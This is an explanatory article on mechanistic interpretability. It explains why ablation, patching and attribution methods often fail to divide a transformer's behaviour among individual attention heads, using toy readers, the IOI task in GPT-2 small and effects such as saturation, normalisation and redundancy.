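# Why credit for a transformer's internal state often cannot be divided among its attention heads

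## What are attention heads, and how is credit assigned to them?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 144 heads, and larger models have thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, want to know which heads are responsible for a given behaviour and how much each one contributes. Sometimes they can find out, but often the question has no good answer for single heads because their contributions combine in ways that are hard to separate. The usual measurements then disagree with one another or are near zero for every head.

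### The residual stream is a running sum

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small). Each layer has a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

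Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in a way that much later work on heads has adopted. Layers do not overwrite the vector at a position; they add to it. The running vector is the residual stream, and heads and MLP blocks communicate only through it. A head's work has three steps:

1. It multiplies the stream vector at each available position by a matrix $W_V$, which gives one value vector per position.
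2. It takes a weighted average of those value vectors. The weights are the attention pattern, which comes from comparing the current position's vector with the others and passing the comparison scores through a softmax.
3. It multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at the current position. That result is the head's write.

Textbook descriptions stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the layer's output is just the sum of the separate writes. Nothing in this step is an approximation. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the resulting formula for the vector that arrives at a layer, at token position $i$:

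$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ encodes its position (some models have no such term), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the write of component $c$. The sum runs over every component before that layer. The state is either the vector $x_i$ or its projection onto a chosen direction. At the end of GPT-2 small, the sum has 158 terms, ignoring constants: two embeddings, 144 head writes and 12 MLP writes.

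### Why the sum does not divide the effect

This itemised list does not by itself give each head's share of the behaviour, because the components that read the state are not all linear. A linear component's response to a sum is the sum of its responses to the parts. But later heads put their comparison scores through a softmax, and MLP neurons put their inputs through a curved function. A normalisation step also rescales the state before these components read it, and again before the unembedding. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model that uses RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its entries. One head's write therefore changes the scale at which later components read every other write.

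In a made-up example, one head writes 1, another writes 2, and a later component squares their sum to get 9. The first head alone would have produced 1 and the second alone 4. The remaining 4 comes from the two together, and the arithmetic doesn't assign it to either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this kind of leftover is zero when the rest of the model is affine (linear plus a constant) over the range of states in question. Otherwise, its size depends on how curved the rest of the model is and how far each of the two inputs moves.

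The terms of the sum also depend on each other. A head in layer 9 computes its write from a state that already contains the writes of layers 0 to 8, so replacing an early write alters the later ones too. Anyone measuring credit therefore has to decide whether to let later components respond to the change. The additive picture looks cleanest in the work of Elhage and colleagues partly because they mostly studied toy models of at most two layers, left out the MLP blocks and set normalisation aside.

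### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence about credit comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John". A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

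The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a competing one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name received 49% of the probability on average, since other words can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower IOI accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name ranks above every other token, not just the other name.

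Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other metrics for assigning partial credit. It is close to a linear function of the final state, so a write that favours "Mary" by one unit adds about one unit to it, whatever the other heads have done. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Accuracy is even less suitable, because it registers only the contribution that pushes the model over a threshold. However, if a run starts out favouring the wrong name, damage that flattens all the predictions also raises the logit difference, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

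The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced has three primary name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). It also has eight backup name movers, which they identified by knocking out the primary heads: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9.

### Reading a write and replacing it

The cheapest measurement changes nothing in the model. Take a head's write $\Delta_h$ at the last position and compare it with the directions that the unembedding matrix assigns to the two names:

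$$D_h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot \Delta_h$$

The vectors $u$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens, with the fixed weights of the final normalisation folded in, and $\sigma$ is the normalisation's scale, frozen at its value in the ordinary run. This calculation is called direct logit attribution, and its result is the head's direct effect. Freezing $\sigma$ makes the last step linear, so the direct effects of all components add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Rushing and Nanda (2024) work through the algebra in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

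Reading the write tells a researcher more than reading the attention pattern does. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a question whose answer is "Yuki", where the relevant words in the passage are "Eiffel Tower". One head places an attention weight of 0.30 on those words but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Another places only 0.08 there and contributes 1.3 to the answer's score. (Their version leaves out the final normalisation and splits each write by source position.)

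Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so a head that supplies information to a later head gets no credit for it. The method can also overstate a head's effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports an example from Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model. When each of the 45 components with the highest direct effects was patched in turn and the later layers were allowed to respond, the top two had a significantly lower effect than their direct scores suggested.

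In ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output, runs the rest of the model and compares the result with the original. The measured effect therefore includes how the later layers respond to the change. The choice of replacement matters a good deal.

Replacing a head's output with zero is the simplest option but the hardest to justify, because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and zero removes that too. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which kept the information that a name was due but removed which name it was.

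Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend a third choice, the value that the component takes on another prompt, because the choice of prompt controls what information the experiment removes. For example, if the model is completing "The Colosseum is in", replacing values with those from "The Louvre is in" changes the information about the landmark but preserves the information that the sentence is in English and about a location. Using an Italian version of the sentence instead changes the language and may leave the recall of the fact intact. An ablation result is always relative to the replacement, so a head that writes the same output on both prompts shows no effect, however much the model depends on it.

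The word also covers replacements made in different places. Gema and colleagues, for example, replace a head's query, the vector that helps set its attention pattern, with an average query. The head still produces an output, but the positions it reads from no longer depend on the question.

### Removal, restoration and joint removal

Three definitions come from swapping what heads write between a clean prompt $a$, on which the model behaves normally, and a corrupted prompt $a'$, on which it does not. Let $Y(a)$ be the output score on the clean prompt, and let $Y(a,\,h \leftarrow a')$ be the score when the model runs on $a$ but head $h$ writes what it would have written on $a'$.

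- **Removal effect:** $Y(a) - Y(a,\,h \leftarrow a')$, the loss when one head's write goes missing from an otherwise normal run. A zero or an average can stand in for the write from $a'$.
- **Restoration effect:** $Y(a',\,h \leftarrow a) - Y(a')$, the recovery when one head's normal write goes into a corrupted run.
- **Joint removal effect:** $Y(a) - Y(a,\,S \leftarrow a')$, the loss when a whole set of heads $S$ goes missing at once. Subtract the single removal effects from it and what is left is the interaction among those heads.

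Removing parts of a model and restoring them can identify different parts as important. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting the head's output, the neuron or the word embeddings makes the answer disappear, so removal finds every part. But when parts are restored one at a time in a run on random words, only the neuron brings the answer back, because its clean value already includes what the head and the embeddings supplied. The situation reverses when two heads do the same job. Restoring either one is then enough to bring the answer back, but removing only one changes nothing.

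Papers use a tangle of names for these quantities.

| Quantity | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | direct effect; unembedding-based importance |
| Removal effect | noising; resample ablation (when the replacement comes from another prompt); natural indirect effect in Vaidyanathan and colleagues; total effect in McGrath and colleagues |
| Restoration effect | denoising; causal tracing; pure indirect effect in Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
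| Joint removal effect | group ablation; knockout of a set of heads |

Papers use the term "natural indirect effect" in two ways. It comes from the statistics of cause and effect, where it measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to attention heads in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They followed the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, which keeps the original input and sets the intermediate variable to the value it would have under the changed input. In their example, the model reads "The nurse said that" while one component takes the value it would have for "The man said that". Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's convention, which keeps the changed input and sets the component to the value it would have under the original input.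 If the clean prompt counts as the treatment, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the restoration effect and VanderWeele's is the removal effect.

McGrath and colleagues use "indirect effect" differently, to mean whatever reaches the output by any route except the direct one. Vig and colleagues use "total effect" to mean the result of changing the whole input, not of ablating one component. Before comparing numbers across papers, it is safest to ignore the labels and check which prompt the model ran on and where the inserted value came from.

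### Intervening on the state

A researcher can apply all of these operations to the state itself instead of a single head. They can replace the whole vector at one layer and position with the vector from another prompt. They can also change the vector only along some direction $v$, either by adding a multiple of $v$, which is called steering, or by subtracting the vector's component along $v$, which deletes that direction.

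Such interventions have a built-in size advantage over replacing one head's write. Replacing the whole vector replaces every write that any component has made at that position so far, whereas replacing one head's write directly changes only one term of the sum. After the last layer, replacing the whole vector at the last position must reproduce the other prompt's prediction exactly in any transformer, because the unembedding has no other input there. When adding a direction, the experimenter also chooses its strength, and may push the state further than any real prompt would.

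Small parts of the state can still matter a lot. Wang (2026) deleted a two-dimensional subspace from the residual stream of six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. This removed 82 to 96% of their capacity for induction, which is continuing a repeated pattern by copying what followed its earlier occurrence.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect from intervening on the residual stream than from removing single heads in a Llama-3 model playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Intervening along one direction of the residual stream changed a score based on the two answer tokens by 0.6. Zeroing any one of the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the score by at most 0.072, and zeroing all five together changed it by 0.041. Zeroing all 32 heads of layer 10 changed it by 0.220, which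 showed that the ablation code worked. The five-head result applies only to those heads, which were chosen by where they attend rather than by what they write, and it doesn't show which components put that direction into the residual stream.

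## How can a state matter when no head that builds it seems to?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, changing the state had a much larger effect than removing any of the five heads tested. Several arrangements of heads could produce this gap, and they require different follow-up experiments. A toy model with ten heads is enough to distinguish most of these arrangements.

### Ten heads and three readers

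Each of the ten heads writes 1 unit along the same direction, so the state along that direction is $s = 10$. A later component, the reader, turns $s$ into an output $y$. Removing a head sets its write to 0. In the corrupted run all ten writes are 0, and for now no head changes its write when another one disappears. The reader could take many forms, of which these are three:

- Reader A is linear: $y = s/10$.
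- Reader B saturates, meaning that it stops responding once the state is large enough: $y = \min(s, 4)/4$.
- Reader C responds only to the full state: $y = 1$ if $s = 10$, and $y = 0$ otherwise.

All three readers output 1 in the ordinary run and 0 when every head is removed, so deleting the whole direction has the same effect in each case. Removing a single head has a very different effect depending on the reader.

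| Reader | Removal effect of one head | Restoration effect of one head | Joint removal effect of all ten | Interaction | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (sum 1) | 0.1 (sum 1) | 1 | 0 | small additive shares |
| B | 0 (sum 0) | 0.25 (sum 2.5) | 1 | +1 | redundancy |
| C | 1 (sum 10) | 0 (sum 0) | 1 | −9 | serial dependence |

If $f(s)$ is the reader's output, adding the ten heads one at a time moves it from $f(0)$ to $f(10)$ in ten steps. The joint removal effect is the total change, $f(10) - f(0)$. Removing a single head measures only the last step, $f(10) - f(9)$, and restoring a single head measures only the first, $f(1) - f(0)$.

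Reader A's output rises in ten equal steps, so any one step is representative. Reader B's rises in four steps of 0.25 at the bottom and is flat for the six above, so it doesn't change until the seventh head is removed. Reader C's entire rise is in the top step. Removing any one of the ten heads alone measures that same step, so each removal has an effect of 1, even though the output can fall by only 1 in total.

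Vaidyanathan and colleagues also define an interaction term for each individual head as its removal effect minus its restoration effect, or the top step minus the bottom one. It is 0 for reader A, −0.25 for reader B and +1 for reader C. Their results are easy to misread because these signs are the reverse of those in the table, so a negative value for a single head goes with a positive interaction for the group.

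### Small shares that add up

With reader A, the single-head measurements are correct, and the only problem is that an effect of 0.1 is small. Suppose the removal effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over $n$ prompts then has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so an effect of 0.1 is two standard errors above zero at 100 prompts. If 100 heads contributed equally instead of ten, each effect would be 0.01, and reaching two standard errors would take 10,000 prompts, which is a lot of computation but still possible.

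The wrong score can make this case look like redundancy. Suppose the experimenter counts an answer as right whenever $y$ is above 0.5. Removing up to four heads from reader A then leaves the score unchanged, and removing a fifth lowers it. The model is still linear, and the score stays the same for the first four removals only because of the scoring rule.

### Redundancy

With reader B, more prompts would not help, because the true effect of removing any one head is 0. The heads matter only in that enough of them must be present.

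A less extreme version of this pattern exists in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for the name-mover head 9.9 on the IOI task. Putting the head's normal output into a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest restoration effect of any head. Removing that output from a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29.

Weak effects from ablating single heads don't by themselves show whether the heads contribute additively or substitute for each other. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports single-head ablations in models that take both images and text. It concludes that information from the image reaches the text through many heads rather than one specialised head, which would be true of the heads behind either reader A or reader B. In a more informative experiment,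 it ablated many heads at once. When more than 50% of the heads were ablated, the resulting scores identified a smaller set of heads that did the job equally well.

Redundancy would explain that. With three of the ten heads removed, reader B is still at its ceiling, and each remaining head has a removal effect of 0. With seven removed, $s$ is 3 and each remaining head has a removal effect of 0.25. For reader A, a head's removal effect is 0.1 however many others are missing. The experiment doesn't prove redundancy, since other interactions among heads could also favour a high ablation share, but purely additive shares would not predict the result.

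Redundancy also makes the list of "important" heads depend on the order in which a search tests them. Suppose an algorithm deletes heads one at a time and makes a deletion permanent whenever the output stays the same. Of the ten heads behind reader B, it deletes the first six it tries and keeps the other four. Depending on the order, it can end with any of 210 sets of four, each of which preserves the output.

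Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, think something similar happens in real models. They ran a search of this kind on a copying task in five Pythia models, a family of open models often used in research. The search returned different sets of connections, or circuits, for different groups of rare or common tokens, but a circuit found with one group generally worked for the others too. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers think the circuits differ because many connections are individually dispensable, so a small change in the input can affect which ones the search keeps.

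### Heads that need each other

Reader C presents the opposite problem. Removing any one head has a noticeable effect, but the effects add up to ten times the output, so summing them gives the heads too much credit.

The table labels this pattern serial dependence because in a transformer it usually arises when a later head relies on an earlier one. Reader C isn't serial, though, because its ten heads write in parallel and the reader requires all of them. In a true chain, where each head just copies what the previous one wrote, every removal effect is also 1 and the interaction is also −9. But restoring any one head brings back the whole output, because the later heads copy the restored write. The negative interaction shows only that the output depends on all the heads, so the restoration effect is needed to tell whether restoring one makes the others write too.

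Real serial heads can look more like reader C than like the pure chain. In the IOI circuit, some heads detect that a name occurs twice, and the S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, in all 36 pairs they formed from these two groups. Head 5.5, one of the detectors, has the second-largest removal effect of all 144 heads but a restoration effect of just 0.02. What it writes helps little in a corrupted run because the other heads it works with have no repeated name to detect.

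### AND gates, OR gates and the direction of patching

Heimersheim and Nanda explained these differences with logic gates. Two sender components feed a receiver, and only the receiver connects to the output. An AND gate needs both senders, while an OR gate needs just one.

Their "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit is an AND gate, so removal finds all three components and restoration finds only the receiver. With an OR gate, restoration finds all three and removal finds only the receiver. (In the OR case, their text prints "denoising" at one point where the argument requires noising.)

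Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that in real transformers, components in series form AND structures, and parallel components, such as backup heads, form OR structures. A researcher who only removes components will therefore tend to miss redundant heads, and one who only restores them will tend to miss heads that need a partner. This argument treats every effect as all or nothing, although real effects come in degrees, as head 9.9 shows.

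Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added an ADDER gate, whose inputs simply sum, and built all three gates into a one-layer transformer with two heads. In the AND and OR versions the heads are identical, and each contributes 1 to a sum $x$. Only the next step differs:

$$\text{AND: } y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) \qquad\qquad \text{OR: } y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

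ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the AND version gives 1 only if both heads are present, and the OR version gives 1 if at least one is. Examining the heads alone can't show whether they are redundant or indispensable, because that depends on how later parts of the model use their outputs.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the connections in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit by which direction of patching found them, then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, though this result is partly built into the sorting, since single removals had already failed to find those connections.

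Removing heads one at a time and restoring them one at a time can both show no effect for every head. Suppose a reader outputs 1 when $s$ is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. Removing one head leaves $s$ at 9 and restoring one head brings it to 1, so neither crosses the threshold and both effects are 0. In terms of logic gates, this is an OR over the 252 possible groups of five heads, with an AND inside each group. Single-head experiments only test the steps between 10 and 9 and between 0 and 1, but the output changes between 4 and 5. Detecting that change requires removing at least six heads at once or restoring at least five.

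### Duplicate information or a ceiling

Reader B shows both redundancy and saturation. So does the OR gate of Chen and colleagues, whose formula amounts to a ceiling of 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) had already used the same two-input network to illustrate saturation in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. But duplicate information can occur without a ceiling, and vice versa.

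Suppose first that the ten heads are exact copies but the reader is linear. Each head carries all the information, yet removing one still lowers the reader's output by 0.1. The reader responds to the size of the state, and removing a head shrinks it, so duplicate information alone does not eliminate the effect of removing a head.

Now suppose the reader is B but the heads carry different information. Each detects a different sign that a text is in French, such as an accent, a street name or a common verb, and writes 1 when it finds its sign. On a page with all ten signs, removing any one head doesn't change B's output. On a page with only three, $s$ is 3, and removing any one of the three active heads lowers B's output by 0.25. The zero effects on the first page are due to the ceiling and would poorly predict the heads' effects on other pages.

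Two measurements separate the possibilities. The first tests for a ceiling by subtracting 7 units directly from the state and again removing the heads one at a time. With reader B, the effects of the removals rise from 0 to 0.25, while with reader A they stay at 0.1. Several steps in a transformer can act as ceilings, including the attention softmax. The second measurement tests for duplicates by recording what each head writes across many different prompts. The writes of duplicate heads rise and fall together, but those of the French detectors diverge when the texts vary.

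Chen and colleagues found some evidence that duplicates are common in the OR gates of the IOI circuit. Nearly all of these gates took inputs from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. Heads can share a function label without carrying identical information, so this suggests duplication but doesn't prove it.

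Information theory offers another way to look for duplicates. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, define redundant information as information available from several sources independently. They recorded the length of each head's output vector while a model generated 100 tokens, and estimated the redundancy between every pair of heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads hurt performance on maths problems less than adding noise to random ones, which fits the idea that other heads can supply what is missing. However, a vector's length leaves out its direction, so two heads could score as redundant while writing unrelated things. The measure also does not show whether the reader has a ceiling.

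The word "redundant" has other meanings. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) calls a head causally redundant if replacing its output barely changes the combined output of the attention heads. It calls a head information redundant if adding image or text tokens barely changes the information the head carries. Neither definition requires another head to do the same job, so a head that does nothing would satisfy both.

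Redundancy can also arise with a linear reader and no ceiling, if a second head changes its write when the first is removed. Suppose a primary head writes 1 and a backup head writes 0, but the backup writes 1 whenever the primary is missing. Removing either head alone causes no loss, and removing both causes a loss of 1, just as with an OR gate. Unlike the ceiling case, where the remaining heads write the same values as before, here the backup's write changes from 0 to 1 when the primary is removed.

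Experimenters usually look for such jumps with direct logit attribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that this method becomes less accurate further from the output and argues that this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

It is also hard to tell from one head's scores which other heads it is redundant with. Four of the backup name movers have smaller removal effects than restoration effects, so they look like stand-ins for the primary name movers. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the primary group, the removal effects of three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) changed by at most 0.02. The removal effect of head 10.2, which had looked far less redundant by its own scores, grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

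### Writes that cancel

So far every head has pushed the state the same way. Suppose instead that seven heads write +1 and three write −1, so that $s = 4$, and the reader is linear. Removing a supporting head lowers the output by 0.1, and removing an opposing head raises it by 0.1. The interaction is 0 and the single-head effects are accurate. Here the group effect is misleading, because removing three supporting and three opposing heads together leaves the output unchanged even though each of the six affects it.

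Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found two groups of heads in Pythia-410M whose effects nearly cancel. The model saw four labelled pairs of numbers and had to infer the rule and label a fifth. The score was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing eight heads that supported the right answer lowered the score by 0.25, and removing six that opposed it raised the score by 0.29. Removing all fourteen together left the score unchanged.

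The model was not good at this task. Its accuracy on a two-way choice was 54.6%, rising to 61.4% without the opposing heads. In the other five combinations of model and task, cancellation was only partial. In Pythia-1B, for instance, the two groups had effects of 0.99 and −0.21 on a related task, and removing both caused a loss of 0.78. In all six cases, the joint effect was within 0.09 of the sum of the two group effects, so the effects were mostly additive.

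Opposing heads also make it hard to judge whether a list of heads is complete. In the toy example, any four of the seven supporting heads alone give $s = 4$, the same as the full model. A researcher could leave out three supporters and all three opponents and still seem to have explained everything. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One partial remedy is to compare the model's full output distribution before and after, rather than a single score, but this also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

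Cancellation can also hide a single head when its write has two opposing effects. If a head adds 1 to the output directly but causes a later head to write 0.9 less, removing it lowers the output by only 0.1. The same cancellation occurs with backup heads, because the primary head's write both adds to the answer and suppresses the backup. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups replace about 70% of what a removed component contributed, so a head with a direct effect of 1 would have a removal effect of about 0.3.

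*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of cancellation in tests of a fast approximation to activation patching. The approximation badly underestimated the effects of certain MLP components, one of which had a direct effect 12.2 times as large as its total effect. When two large quantities nearly cancel, a small error in either can be larger than what is left. Comparing a component's direct effect with its removal effect reveals the problem.

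Averaging can also make a head seem unimportant when it helps on some prompts and hurts on others. A head that adds 1 to the score on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has a mean removal effect of 0. To avoid this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimated effect for each pair of prompts before averaging, but the result no longer shows whether the head helped or hurt.

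## How do saturating steps hide a head's contribution?

In the toy model, Reader B abruptly stopped responding once the state reached 4. Real transformers also have saturating steps, though most are smoother. The four saturating steps are the softmax that produces the output probabilities, the normalisation that rescales the state, the softmax inside each attention head, and the activation functions of the MLP neurons. Each can make a head's removal effect much smaller than its share of the joint effect.

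### The output probability

Suppose only two tokens compete and six heads each add 1 to the logit difference $d$, with nothing else contributing. The correct token then has probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 0.9975 at $d = 6$. Removing one head lowers $d$ to 5 and the probability to 0.9933, a drop of 0.0042. Removing all six lowers the probability to 0.5, a drop of 0.4975, which is about 20 times the sum of the six single drops. Measuring each head by restoring it alone overestimates their combined effect instead. Adding one head to a run in which all six are missing raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, a gain of 0.231, and six such gains sum to 1.39, which exceeds the maximum possible probability of 1.

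The logit difference avoids this problem, because removing each head lowers it by 1 and the six drops sum to 6. The log-probability doesn't help here. It is just as flat near certainty, and the joint drop is 27 times the sum of the single drops. (When the right token is improbable, the log-probability falls by almost as much as the logit and works much better.) Accuracy is even worse, because removing any five of the heads leaves it at 100%.

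The logit difference is imperfect too, because it depends on which competing token the experimenter picks. Kramár and colleagues point out that this token may not be meaningful when several completions are plausible, and they used the log-probability for their reported results.

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to divide the probability itself to detect a model's made-up answers. They apply the unembedding and softmax to the state before and after each block, and credit the block with the change in probability. These credits add up exactly, but they depend on the order of the layers. If the six heads above sat in six successive layers, the first would get 0.231 and the last 0.0042, even though their writes are identical.

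Lu and colleagues divide credit among the heads in a layer in proportion to the exponential of each head's logit contribution. If one head adds 1 to the logit and another subtracts 1, this rule gives them 88% and 12% of whatever the layer contributed, so both get credit of the same sign. These shares may still be useful inputs for a detector, but they don't measure what each head did.

### Normalisation

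Even the logit difference is linear only in the normalised state. Suppose the state has a component of 10 along the direction that favours the right answer (the target direction) and a component of 10 at right angles to it. Its length is $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.14, and dividing by that length gives a target component of 0.707. Removing a head that wrote 1 unit along the target direction lowers this to $9/\sqrt{181}$, or 0.669, a drop of 0.038. If the length had stayed at 14.14, the drop would have been 0.071. Removing the head also shortened the state, so normalisation scaled up what remained and hid nearly half of the loss.

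If ten heads each wrote 1 unit of the target, their single drops sum to 0.38, while removing all ten costs the full 0.707. For a small write along the target $t$, with $o$ for the component at right angles, the hidden fraction is:

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + o^2}$$

Because of the rescaling, removing a head can change the target value even if the head wrote nothing along the target. Removing 1 unit of the other component raises the target value by 0.036, so a head that wrote that unit would seem to work against the answer. Removing a head that wrote 1 unit of each component would not change the target value, because it would shrink the state without changing its direction.

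How much this rescaling hides in a real model depends on how much of the state's length lies along the target. If the target accounts for 1% of the squared length, the rescaling hides only about 1% of a write that lies entirely along the target. But real writes also have other components, and removing those changes the length too. Rushing and Nanda identified this rescaling as one source of self-repair, in which the rest of the model makes up for a removed part.

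Both 0.038 and 0.071 are legitimate measures of the head's contribution. Removing the head's write changes the normalised value by 0.038, while direct logit attribution gives 0.071 because it holds the normalisation scale fixed.

### The attention softmax

The softmax inside an attention head has the same flat region as the one that produces the output probabilities. If one position's comparison score is 6 higher than the only other position's, it gets a weight of 0.9975, and lowering the score by 1 only reduces the weight to 0.9933. An earlier head whose output raised the score by that 1 will therefore seem to have done very little.

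Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a second way for the effect to vanish, which can occur even when no single weight is close to 1. Let position $j$ have score $a_j$ and weight $s_j$, and let $g_j$ be the rate at which the output logit $z$ rises with that weight. Raising $a_j$ increases $s_j$ at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and lowers every other weight $s_k$ at the rate $s_j s_k$. Since the weights sum to 1, the two changes combine into:

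$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Each term of the sum is another position's weight times the difference in usefulness between the two positions. If the positions that receive attention carry similar values, the differences among them are close to 0. The remaining positions may carry very different values, but their weights are close to 0, so every term is small. The terms are also small in the first case, where $s_j$ is close to 1, because all the other weights are then tiny.

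In their example, three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Ablating either of the first two scores alone moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating both moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The gradient of the output is 0 with respect to each of the first two scores, although it is 1 with respect to each of their weights. This is an OR gate inside a single attention head, where the duplicates are token positions rather than other heads. If two earlier heads each raised one of the two scores, removing either head alone would leave the output at 1.

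Edin and colleagues searched for such cases in real models. They selected attention patterns that contained at least one of the most important 1% of weights, had at least two weights above 0.01, and had nearly equal values of $g$ at those positions. Every input had some of these patterns, with an average of 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these patterns, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

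These counts are less striking than they seem. LLaMA-3.2 1B, one of the models, has 512 heads, so a text of 336 tokens (the average in one dataset) produces about 170,000 attention patterns. The selection rule also nearly guarantees that the chosen positions can replace each other. The experiment shows that the mechanism operates in real models, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical head's contribution the mechanism hides.

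### Thresholds in the MLP

An MLP neuron can hide heads' contributions at the bottom of its range. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input would be +1, but four heads each lower it by 1, making it −3, so the neuron outputs 0. Removing any one head raises the input only to −2, which leaves the output at 0, while removing all four raises both the input and the output to 1. The four heads together keep the neuron off, but none of them individually has a removal effect.

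GPT-2 uses a smoother function called GELU, which dips slightly below zero before it flattens out. It gives −0.004 at −3, −0.046 at −2 and 0.841 at +1. Removing one head now lowers the neuron's output by 0.04, while removing all four raises it by 0.85. The effect of removing one head is about 20 times smaller than the effect of removing all four, and has the opposite sign.

### What a gradient measures

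Ablating every component separately soon becomes expensive. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, each of which would need its own run. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

Here $a$ is a component's output on the clean prompt, $a'$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_a M$ is the slope of the output score $M$ with respect to $a$. One backward pass gives the slopes for all components.

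A slope describes an infinitesimal change, so on a flat stretch it is even more misleading than an ablation. With the six heads above and the probability as the score, the slope at $d = 6$ is 0.0025, which makes the gradient estimate for each head 0.0025. This is below the 0.0042 effect of removing one head, which is itself far below an equal share of the joint effect, 0.083.

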